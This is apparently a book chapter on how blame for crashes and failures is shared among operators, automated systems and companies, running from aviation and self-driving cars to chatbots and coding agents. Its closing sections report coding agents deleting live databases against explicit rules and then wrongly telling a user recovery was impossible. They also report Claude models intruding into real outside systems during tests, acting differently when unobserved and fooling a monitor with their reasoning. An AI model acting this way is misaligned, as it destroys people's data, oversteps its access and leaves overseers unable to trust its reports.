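Like the hosting company, carmakers choose names, warnings and approval prompts, but a driver who misunderstands them can kill someone. Prosecutors, juries and regulators have also spent years deciding who was at fault when a partly automated vehicle crashed. Driving is therefore a harder test of the four positions than lost files are.

### Pilots who answered for the autopilot

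Elish developed the idea of the moral crumple zone from accidents in which machines had taken over most of the control but people kept the responsibility. In one, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people on board.

1. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without them and handed control to the pilots.
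2. The plane also switched to a mode in which the computer no longer prevented the pilots from stalling it.
3. One of the junior pilots raised the nose, although a pilot has to lower it to recover from a stall.
4. Another pilot tried to correct this, but neither could feel what the other was doing with the controls.
5. The nose rose so steeply that the computer treated its own readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning came back.

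French investigators cited the pilots' responses, the crew's training and the feedback from the plane's systems, but American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this plane. CNN didn't mention this until the second half of its story.

Elish traces the pilots' position to two rules. For decades, American regulations have made the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flight the software controls. Regulators also count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. So when the handover causes a crash, the autopilot still counts as having worked, and only the pilot is left to blame. Yet research on automation shows that people who mostly watch a machine pay less attention and lose their skills, so they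 are poorly prepared to take over in an emergency.

Elish points out that a crumple zone can form without anyone planning it, and nothing in her account suggests that Airbus designed the handover so that pilots would take the blame. But ignorance is a weaker excuse now than in 2009, because a company that relies on a last-second handover can predict that the person will often fail and that the public will blame them for it.

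Not every automated system produces a crumple zone. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. It indicated to technicians that it had not delivered a dose when it had, and the technicians largely escaped blame. Elish points out that the public heard about the accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. She expects crumple zones to form mostly in the immediate aftermath of a well-publicised accident. If she is right, a company's statements in the first few days matter more than anything it publishes later. Elish chose her cases to illustrate how the pattern arises, so they can't show how common it is.

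### The Uber crash in Arizona

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not prosecute anyone, reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in its 2019 report.

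| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | It kept changing its classification, between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object |
| 1.2 | It recognised that a collision was imminent, but Uber had programmed it to wait a second before reacting |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alarm and began to slow down |
| 0.02 | Vasquez took hold of the steering wheel |

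Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its earlier data on where she was heading. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently. The car was a modified Volvo, and Uber's software disabled Volvo's own emergency braking, which Elish says would probably have stopped the car in time. Uber had also cut its test crews from two people to one.

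Vasquez had been looking down at her phone for about a third of the trip. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising its safety drivers weakly and failing to guard against their complacency. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and the state's lax oversight as contributing factors.

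People assigned blame well before the investigation was finished. Headlines first focused on Uber but shifted to the driver within days, according to MIT Technology Review's *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (2019). Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver, Vasquez, might face charges. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash, and prosecutors cleared the company of criminal liability in 2019. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' probation.

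Vasquez is a less sympathetic figure than the Air France pilots, who were at least trying to save their plane. Uber paid her to watch the road, and people who want blame to match fault should blame her for not doing so when she could have. But Uber had removed the emergency braking and the second crew member, and had given the remaining one a job that people are known to do badly. The company could deserve a large share of the moral blame without having committed a crime, because a prosecutor has to decide whether each party broke a particular law, not which contributed most. Vasquez was a moral crumple zone to the extent that the public took her conviction to settle who was morally to blame as well.

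### Cars with names, voices and faces

Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014), in *The Mind in the Machine*, tested whether giving a self-driving car a name and a voice changes how much people blame it for a crash. They put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, some had a car that controlled its own steering and speed, and some had the same self-driving car with a female voice and the name Iris. Everyone then had a crash that another driver caused and that was almost impossible to avoid. People blamed the self-driving car more than the ordinary one, but they blamed it less when it had the name and voice. They also trusted Iris more, so they may have assumed that the car was competent and had done what it could.

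Critics of human-like design would have expected the opposite, since they worry that a name and voice make people more likely to blame the machine. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi also found that an investment company's brand suffered more when its faulty algorithm had a human name. The results may differ because the algorithm had made a mistake and Iris had not. A pleasant voice might lead people to blame a machine less when someone else is clearly at fault, but not when the machine is. Neither experiment compared a faulty machine with a faultless one, so this is only a guess.

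A car's front can also look like a face, with headlights for eyes and a grille for a mouth. In *From Cute to Incompetent*, Messer, Pape and colleagues gave some cars a baby face by enlarging the headlights and shrinking the grille. They asked people how responsible the car was for an accident, and varied how much of the driving it did. Engineers rate automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At level 3, it drives itself in some conditions, but the driver must take over when the car signals. At level 5, it needs no driver.

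In the first of three studies, with 262 participants, a baby face reduced the responsibility people assigned to a level 3 car but increased it for a level 5 car. The third study suggested that this was because a baby face made a car with a driver seem well-meaning, but made a fully autonomous car seem less capable and less well-meaning. A manufacturer that reused a successful design from its assisted cars in its driverless ones could therefore attract more blame. However, participants rated the car, and the effect on the manufacturer might differ.

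### Who gets the blame when a person and a machine share the driving

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020), participants read about cars that had killed a pedestrian while two drivers shared control. If only one driver had made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. But if a human and a machine had both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have.

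*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) seems to contradict this. The study compared automated cars with human drivers who made mistakes in similar situations. Participants made some allowance for difficulty but blamed the automated cars more, even in situations they thought were harder for a machine.

The two results are compatible because the experiments tested different situations. Franklin and colleagues compared a machine driver with a human driver, while Awad and colleagues put both in the same car. People may judge a machine harshly when it is the only driver, and more leniently when there is also a person to blame. A manufacturer that wants to avoid blame would then do best to keep a human nominally in charge, even if that human can do very little. Nyilasy and colleagues' lending experiments, in which an employee received more of the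 blame when working with an AI system than with a human colleague, suggest that the pattern is not limited to cars.

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), Beckers and colleagues report that participants held the driver primarily responsible for a crash even though they recognised that automation had made it harder to prevent. This fits poorly with the Path Model, in which blame for an accident depends on both the capacity and the obligation to prevent it. Participants may have thought that the driver's duty to watch the road mattered more than the capacity to prevent the crash, or that the driver could have avoided the problem by not relying on the automation in the first place.

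Other experiments had more mixed results. Messer and colleagues describe work by McManus and Rutchick in which people blamed drivers less when the drivers had less influence over the outcome. They also describe a study of a fatal crash, by Copp and colleagues, in which participants mostly held the human driver accountable whether or not the driver was supposed to monitor the car. But participants also held the manufacturer accountable.

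Manufacturers may even get blame they don't deserve. In *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) described to participants accidents that were another vehicle's fault. Participants considered the innocent car's manufacturer more liable if the car was automated than if a human was driving it. The automated car drew their attention, and they imagined ways it could have avoided the crash. This supports Shariff and colleagues' worry that excessive blame could delay safer cars.

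A company can respond by publishing facts about who was at fault, but even an accurate list of which driver broke the rules can leave out how the automated car contributed. Between 2015 and 2017, Google released the accident record of its test cars and said that human drivers had caused all but one of the crashes. Elish notes that a surprising number were rear-end collisions. She suggests that the cars may have driven more cautiously than the people behind them expected. If so, those drivers took all the blame for crashes that the cars' driving helped cause.

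### What Tesla's names and warnings tell drivers

Tesla has sold driver assistance systems called Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. The names suggest that the car can drive itself, but Tesla tells owners to watch the road and stay ready to take over.

*Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, summarises the court record of a 2019 crash in Florida. According to the record, Tesla had released a commercial with a caption saying that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Its owner's manual told drivers to hold the wheel and to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software let them switch it on elsewhere.

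The evidence that the names mislead people is suggestive but incomplete. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator, concluded that the word "Autopilot" makes people think the driver is not in control, and noted that other carmakers generally use terms such as "assist". A survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany found that 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself. That is a small minority, but these drivers are dangerous if they take their eyes off the road. However, an expert witness who argued that the names had confused drivers admitted that she had no scientific study to support this.

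Elish reports that in 2015 Tesla proposed having drivers approve each automatic lane change by using the turn signal, much as users approve a coding agent's actions by pressing a button. Around the same time, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the steering software was "not a case of abdicating responsibility". A turn signal is a better safeguard than eighty prompts full of code, because a driver can check the mirror to see whether the lane is clear. But it also makes every lane change the driver's decision, including one in which the car then steers badly.

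In court, Tesla has generally blamed the driver. It won a 2023 trial over a fatal crash in California after arguing that "classic human error" was the cause. Its lawyers showed jurors testimony that the driver had a drink earlier that evening, according to Fortune (2023). The plaintiffs said the car had malfunctioned and steered too sharply.

### The Benavides verdict

The Florida case went differently. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving home on a dark two-lane road with Autopilot on. He pressed the accelerator, which overrode the system's 45 mph limit and took the car to 62 mph. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

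McGee had done a great deal wrong. He accepted that it was his job to watch for stop signs, and that he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet if he had looked up. In the three months he owned the car, its monitoring system gave him 23 "strikeouts" for not paying attention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and resuming Autopilot.

Tesla also played a part. It recorded the strikeouts but did not significantly restrict McGee's use of Autopilot, and it let him use the system on a kind of road that its own manual ruled out. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the SUV and a pedestrian, but it did not brake or warn him about them. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had switched off the automatic braking. McGee testified that he expected Autopilot to stop for a parked car.

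The role of the name "Autopilot" is less clear. There was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial, and he said that Musk's statements had not affected his decision to buy the car. He had probably watched online videos about its features, including one of people driving with their hands off the wheel. He could have formed the wrong idea about Autopilot from those, or from driving the car for three months, when it usually did what he wanted.

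Tesla told the press that a distracted driver had caused the crash and that it had "nothing to do with" Autopilot (Fortune, 2025). But Judge Beth Bloom let the main claims go to a jury. She wrote that McGee's admission that he had driven unsafely did not automatically make him solely responsible, especially as he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports that she also allowed the claim that Tesla had failed to warn drivers, partly because the risks might be hard to find in a manual that owners read on the car's touchscreen. If few drivers will find a warning, its existence is a poor reason to blame them.

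In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% (Marquette Law School, 2025). The jurors put total compensation at about $129 million, and Tesla owed 33% of that, or about $43 million. They also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate the victims. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the plaintiffs.

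Tesla's supporters argue that the punitive award is inconsistent with the jury's division of fault. In a brief for the appeal, the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) contends that the award has no legal basis because Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible, and stresses that the jury considered the driver primarily responsible. The second point is weak as a claim about blame, because the percentages compare what each party contributed to one crash, whereas punitive damages depend on how badly Tesla behaved. A company could be a third at fault for an accident and still have acted outrageously. People can reasonably dispute whether Tesla did.

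Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal (2026). Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also wants the court to throw out the verdict, listed the case as pending that summer. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026. Electrek noted that the state attorney general's office later made overlapping arguments to the appeals court.

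In its statement about a distracted driver, Tesla blamed a person, so people who favour that approach have to insist here too on naming the company. The verdict fits better with the view that blame should match fault, because the jury held both parties responsible and assigned the larger share to the driver.

A different crash shows why the driver's share of the blame can't be ruled out in advance. In Texas, a Tesla Model 3 hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. Investigators found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. A notice that mentioned only Tesla after that crash would have misled the public.

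### California's action over the names

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) challenged the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" without having to show that they had caused any particular crash. In December 2025 it adopted a judge's finding that both names were misleading and broke state law. Tesla had also advertised that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced a milder penalty, giving Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot" before it risked a 30-day suspension of its dealer licence.

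The judge wrote that Tesla's choice of name followed a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (quoted in Electrek, 2026). This finding concerns what Tesla wanted buyers to believe the car could do. It does not establish blame steering, which would require showing that Tesla chose the name so that drivers would be blamed after crashes. But Tesla has known for years that critics consider the name misleading, and it has kept blaming drivers in court.

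Tesla avoided the suspension by dropping "Autopilot" from its California marketing. It had already renamed "Full Self-Driving" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In February 2026 it still sued to overturn the ruling, saying the DMV had "wrongfully and baselessly" called it a false advertiser, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*. Tesla argued that nobody could buy one of its cars without seeing "clear and repeated statements" about the system's limits, MotorBiscuit reported.

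This argument assumes that buyers combine the information in the name and the warnings, but drivers may not do so. They see the warnings when they buy the car or switch the system on, but they use the name whenever they talk or think about the system. The label "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" now contains both messages, so drivers have to work out how a car can fully drive itself and still need supervision.

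Buyers have had less success than the regulator. In October 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that Californians who said Tesla had misled them about Full Self-Driving could not sue as a group. The court held that the case raised too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen, and it did not decide whether the advertising was false, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The drivers have asked the full court to reconsider. If the ruling stands, a company that creates a misleading impression through a product's name, a website and its chief executive's remarks will be harder to sue than one that puts a single false sentence in every contract.

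Tesla has gone further in Europe, where it has begun to call the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its websites. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reported that Tesla made the change while seeking approval from regulators there. When the Dutch authorities approved a more restrictive version in April 2026, they stated that a car with it "is not self-driving". The change shows that Tesla can sell the product under a plainer name. Researchers could also compare how closely drivers watch the road under each name, although the European version's restrictions would complicate the comparison.

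### Manufacturers and laws that accept responsibility

A company can also tell drivers that it will take responsibility for the car's errors, and then do so. In 2015 Volvo's chief executive said the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. Mercedes-Benz made a similar commitment for Drive Pilot, a level 3 system it introduced in Germany in 2022. Drive Pilot let drivers look away from the road in slow motorway traffic, but required them to take over within ten seconds of being alerted. Drivers who ignored the alert remained responsible for the consequences.

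Such promises address blame and liability together. A manufacturer that expects to pay for the car's mistakes has a reason to limit where drivers can use the system. Mercedes set such limits, but Tesla did not prevent drivers from using its system on the road McGee was driving. A company can also reduce what it pays by narrowing the promise's conditions, so drivers need to know exactly when the promise applies.

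Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates cars that drive themselves from cars that only help the driver. A car counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it, ready to step in immediately. The government must authorise each model, and a company, usually the manufacturer, must take responsibility for how it drives.

While an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge" and generally cannot be guilty of an offence that arises from the way the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light. The user-in-charge must still be fit to drive and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. A 2018 law makes the insurer compensate victims first and lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault, so victims don't have to prove that the software was defective before they receive compensation.

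The Act also restricts marketing. The government can reserve words and symbols for authorised vehicles, and it is an offence to promote a car in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can safely drive itself. These rules address the effect of a name before anyone crashes. If they had applied to Tesla's marketing, prosecutors, unlike the Californian buyers, would not have had to prove what each buyer had seen.

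Parts of the Act suit people who want less blame. It provides for inspectors who, like aviation investigators, examine incidents to reduce future risks rather than to establish blame or liability. This protects the people best placed to report what went wrong. But the Act also keeps pressure on those who can fix the problem. Regulators can fine the company or withdraw a model's authorisation, and managers can be prosecuted for giving false information about safety or withholding information about it.

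The Act's protection would not have covered McGee, because Autopilot needed a driver who watched the road. It would not have covered Vasquez either, because a test car that needs a safety driver is not an authorised self-driving car. The law would still have treated both of them as drivers. In June 2025 the government said it expected to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, so no court has tested its distinction between authorised self-driving cars and cars that need a driver.

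The handover may cause the most trouble. An authorised car can issue a "transition demand" for the user to take over within a set period. The user loses immunity when that period ends, even if they are still working out what is going on. The Act requires the demand to be noticeable and the period to be long enough to take over safely, but regulators will have to decide what that means for someone who was reading or half asleep. If they allow too little time, users will be in much the same position as the Air France pilots.

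## Chatbots and AI agents that apologise, disclaim or explain themselves

Carmakers choose a system's name and warnings before they sell it. A chatbot can also write a new explanation of a failure after it happens, and that explanation may depend on how the question is asked. Sometimes nobody at the company has read it. This makes blame steering harder to identify, because the wording may come from a lawyer, a designer, the model's training or a stranger's prompt.

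### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to its answer, people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer also linked to a page that ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied for the reduced fare within a week, but Air Canada refused to pay.

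An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out the link, putting part of the blame on the customer for not following it. Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It also relied on contract terms that it never produced.

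In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Civil Resolution Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". This is the decision's best-known line, but it is the tribunal's own reading of the airline's argument. Taken literally, the argument would also have excused the company for whatever its staff said at the ticket counter, so it was not specifically about AI.

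Rivers replied that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website", and that it made no difference whether information came from a chatbot or a static page. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another. He ordered the airline to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

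The ruling decides who must pay, but it is also a reason to think the airline deserved blame, because it rests on a failure to take care. There is no sign that Air Canada designed the chatbot to attract that blame. The chatbot's answer did not mention responsibility, and employees made the airline's arguments after the dispute had begun. Those arguments did not distract Moffatt, who pursued the airline throughout.

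The ruling has limited legal weight. Steve Hedley, a legal scholar at University College Cork, called it a "low-level decision" in the email exchange *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024) and thought its analysis rather superficial. The airline did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, but it was probably much simpler than current ones, because Moffatt consulted it about three weeks before ChatGPT came out. Rivers's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology, though. California has since barred the more direct excuse that a company's AI acted autonomously.

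### Grok's apology and xAI's silence

On December 28, 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, generated a sexualised image of two young girls at a user's request and posted it publicly. Someone then prompted Grok to write "a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". The resulting note expressed deep regret, described "a failure in safeguards" and said that xAI was reviewing the matter.

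Another prompt asked for "a defiant non-apology". Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* recounts that Grok then wrote a note dismissing the image as "just pixels" and suggesting that people who couldn't handle innovation should log off.

The two notes blame different parties. The apology presents Grok as the culprit and mentions the user's prompt, while xAI appears only as the organisation fixing the problem. The defiant note blames the people who complained. We can't tell from either note what anyone at xAI thought.

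Many news organisations nevertheless reported the apology as if somebody had taken responsibility. The journalist Parker Molloy collected examples in The Present Age's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*. Newsweek's headline began "Elon Musk's Grok Apologizes", Reuters used "Grok says", and CNBC reported that Grok was "urgently fixing" the problem. When Reuters asked xAI for comment, the automatic reply read "Legacy Media Lies". Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) found no acknowledgement on the accounts of Grok, xAI, X's safety team or Musk. That article made clear that a user had requested the apology, but it still described Grok as having "admitted" generating the images.

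Days later, Grok was still producing images of women in underwear or swimsuits. WIRED counted at least 90 in under five minutes, according to Techdirt. By January 6, neither Musk nor xAI had apologised, according to Lorenz (2026) in *Is anyone going to take accountability for this?*. Lorenz compared the coverage to quoting Google's search results as an official statement from Google. The technology journalist Casey Newton had some sympathy for reporters who had asked the company for comment and been left with only Grok's reply. But they could have led with the company's refusal to answer, as Molloy suggested. Reuters did later change its headline.

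It is unknown whether xAI meant Grok to take the blame. The company did not write the apology, and Molloy's view that the headlines were "exactly what xAI wants" is an inference from who benefited. xAI almost certainly saw the headlines, but it did not explain its silence.

No one measured whether the apology led readers to blame xAI less. Several headlines named Musk, and Techdirt reported that governments around the world were opening investigations, so the apology did not stop officials from investigating the company. In Carro's experiments, too, the developer kept its share of the blame when people blamed the AI more. The clearer harm is that readers may have believed xAI was fixing the problem when there was no sign that it was.

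Molloy and Lorenz say that a chatbot's text is not a statement by its company. This is compatible with the Air Canada ruling, which held a company responsible for its chatbot's words, because a company can be responsible for a false statement on its website even if the statement doesn't express its views. Air Canada never decided to accept late applications, but it still had to pay because a customer had relied on the chatbot. By the same reasoning, xAI should be held responsible for Grok's assurance that the company was reviewing the incident, even though no employee had said so.

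### When xAI apologised for itself

xAI had responded differently to another scandal six months earlier, in July 2025, when Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reported that the company apologised in its own name, took Grok offline for a time and blamed a software update. xAI said the update had added an outdated instruction to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation, and that this instruction had led Grok to copy the tone of extremist posts.

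In this apology, xAI identified the organisation responsible and said what it had changed. But it also limited the fault it admitted by saying that the underlying language model was not the cause. A badly trained model is a much more expensive problem than an instruction that a company can delete within hours, and it is worse publicity. xAI also did not say who had written the instruction or who should have caught it.

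The Decoder called the excuse flimsy. Musk had said he wanted to train Grok on "politically incorrect facts", and the revised prompt still included an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI publishes its prompts, so outsiders could read the new one, but they could learn little about the training. The company clearly meant to direct attention to the update, but it is unclear whether it did so because the update was the main cause or because that was the least damaging explanation.

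### Companion chatbots and suicide

Companies have also blamed users through disclaimers and terms of use, which matters most in lawsuits over suicides. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims go ahead, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her case and several others on undisclosed terms, which leaves no finding about who was at fault.

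OpenAI blamed the user more directly in a case brought by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025. In a court filing that November, the company argued that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to any harm. It cited terms of use that required under-18s to have a parent's consent, prohibited users from bypassing safety measures, and warned them not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of information. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

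Such terms may affect who has to pay, but they are poor evidence of who deserves blame. Few people read them, and a teenager in a crisis is among the users least able to act on them. If a distressed teenager can get around a safety measure, perhaps the company should have made it stronger. The number of times ChatGPT recommended help is more relevant because it concerns what the product did, but what else it said in those conversations also matters.

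Character.AI also puts a disclaimer in the box where users type: "everything Characters say is made up." Voinea, Register and colleagues explain in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026) why the disclaimer may protect users less than one would expect. They compare talking to a chatbot with reading a novel or playing a video game, where people can know that a character is fictional and still be deeply moved by it. One woman said she didn't believe her chatbot boyfriend was real, but that his effects on her life were.

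If that is right, most users already know the information in the disclaimer, and knowing it does not remove the chatbot's influence. A company therefore can't argue that users who were hurt must have ignored the warning. Voinea and colleagues recommend notices like this one, but as reminders at important moments and alongside changes to the product. They also suggest use limits for minors, less first-person language and less memory of past conversations.

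Their argument for holding the companies morally responsible starts from the modest standard that creators are responsible for harm their work contributes to if a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen the harm and taken steps to prevent it. They then compare what different creators can know and do after releasing their work.

| Creator | What they can observe | What they can change after release |
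|---|---|---|
| Novelist | Very little about how each reader responds | Almost nothing, short of a revised edition |
| Game developer | Patterns in how people play | Rules and features, through updates |
| Chatbot company | Individual conversations, as they happen | The chatbot's personality, limits and warnings, at any time |

A chatbot company can detect when its product responds badly to people who mention suicide, and can change those responses. When Replika learned that its chatbots were sexually harassing users, for example, it cut back their erotic role-play. By contrast, when reports of more suicides among young men followed the publication of Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, Goethe could not see which readers were in danger or alter the copies they owned.

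Companies also design chatbots in ways that weaken the boundary between fiction and life. A chatbot may greet a user with "I missed you so much when you didn't write yesterday", in an app that looks like the one she uses to text her friends. Voinea and colleagues argue that such design makes some harms foreseeable, even if nobody can predict a particular conversation. It also undercuts the disclaimer that the character is made up, because the rest of the screen encourages the user to forget it.

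A company might respond by monitoring less, so that it could say it had not known. Under the argument, this would not fully excuse the company, because it can foresee emotional dependence from the design alone. Monitoring also has drawbacks, since it means examining very private conversations, and Voinea and colleagues acknowledge that automated tools often misread sarcasm and idioms. Responsibility may also be harder to assign if one company runs the app and another supplies the model, since the operator may see conversations that the developer does not.

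The argument does not establish that a chatbot caused any particular death. Some people see the lawsuits as a moral panic based on weak evidence, and a court would have to examine the facts of each case. But if a chatbot did contribute, "we could not predict what it would say" is a weak defence for a company that could read the conversations and change the product. Voinea and colleagues add that if grave harms keep happening despite serious efforts to prevent them, the company may have to withdraw the chatbot.

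### Coding agents that confess

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit, whose software builds programs from plain-language instructions, deleted the live database of the technology investor Jason Lemkin. It did so during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. According to SFist (2025), the agent then described a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and wrote that it had "panicked". It also wrote that it had been told to show Lemkin all proposed changes before making them.

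The confession directed blame at the agent. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, directed it at the company, writing that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He offered Lemkin a refund and announced that Replit would separate live databases from development ones. Users can verify that change, unlike the agent's claim that it panicked, which also doesn't help anyone prevent another deletion.

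The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the earlier version of the database. He recovered the data himself (Fortune, 2025). Lemkin thought the agent had either made up the answer or not known about the recovery options. A less experienced customer might have believed it and given up. There is no evidence that Replit wanted its agent to sound guilty, so any effect on blame was probably incidental.

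A confession can also make people blame companies more. After Cursor's agent deleted the PocketOS database in April 2026, Crane published its confession as evidence against Cursor and Railway, calling it "the agent on the record, in writing". The agent had listed the safety rules it broke, and he found that they matched Cursor's documented instructions and his own project's rules. He concluded that a rule in a prompt is only advice, and that companies need controls an agent cannot ignore. The agent also said that Crane had never asked it to delete anything, which counted in his favour.

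Others divided the fault differently. The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributed the loss partly to a decision to give the agent access to the company's live systems. That would put some of the blame on PocketOS, although Crane says the agent found the key in a file unrelated to its task. Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, wrote that the agent had decided by itself that deletion was a reasonable step, and that agents have no real sense of how much damage a command can do. That explains why agents need limits, but it is also a reason for a company that invites agents onto its platform to have set those limits earlier.

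Anthropic, which developed the model, received the least attention. Crane presented the incident for the time being as a failure of Cursor, Railway and the backups, and said he would write separately about how far the model was responsible. A first-person confession does not help answer that question, because "I" could refer to Anthropic's model, Cursor's product or both.

### Three accounts of the same incidents

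In 2026 Anthropic had to explain why its Claude models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests required the models to retrieve hidden information from a practice machine. The models were told they had no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the tests and left the connection open. The company's account of the fault changed over about two months.

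| Date | What Anthropic considered at fault |
|---|---|
| July 30 | Mainly the test setup: "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" |
| August 31 | "A failure of operational security, as well as two alignment issues" |
| September | The wrong configuration, and also biased reasoning and recklessness in the models |

(The "harness" is the software that surrounds a model and connects it to tools. An alignment failure is one in which the model itself behaves in a way its developer does not want.)

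Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) stated that Claude had believed the systems it attacked were part of the exercise. The main evidence was that the models had repeatedly written this in their reasoning. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real. It wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims" about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

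Investigators therefore need to check an AI system's excuses as carefully as its confessions. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, was more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Its written reasoning also convinced an automated monitor that nothing real was at stake. An investigator who relied on such statements could excuse a system for a mistaken belief it never had or condemn it for panicking when it had not.

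Anthropic's September account is at least as unfavourable to the company as its July account, though it may seem to shift blame from the company to Claude. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the tests, so it shared responsibility for the wrong configuration. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) stressed that the incidents happened in a third party's environment and that Anthropic's internal security had not contributed. Anthropic could not attribute the models' conduct to a third party in the same way, because it had trained the models. Readers who think of Claude as an independent culprit might miss this.

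Anthropic said that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet, but also that Claude should behave well when other protections fail. It did not treat either the open connection or the models' conduct as an excuse for the other. People who want blame to match fault would ask for something close to this, although the company did not find a single root cause in the models' training.

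In July, Anthropic had also said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It linked this to "blameless postmortems", in which engineers look for causes rather than a culprit. That works well for deciding what to repair, but the organisations whose systems Claude entered can't learn from it how much of the fault was Anthropic's, how much was Irregular's, or who, if anyone, owes them something.

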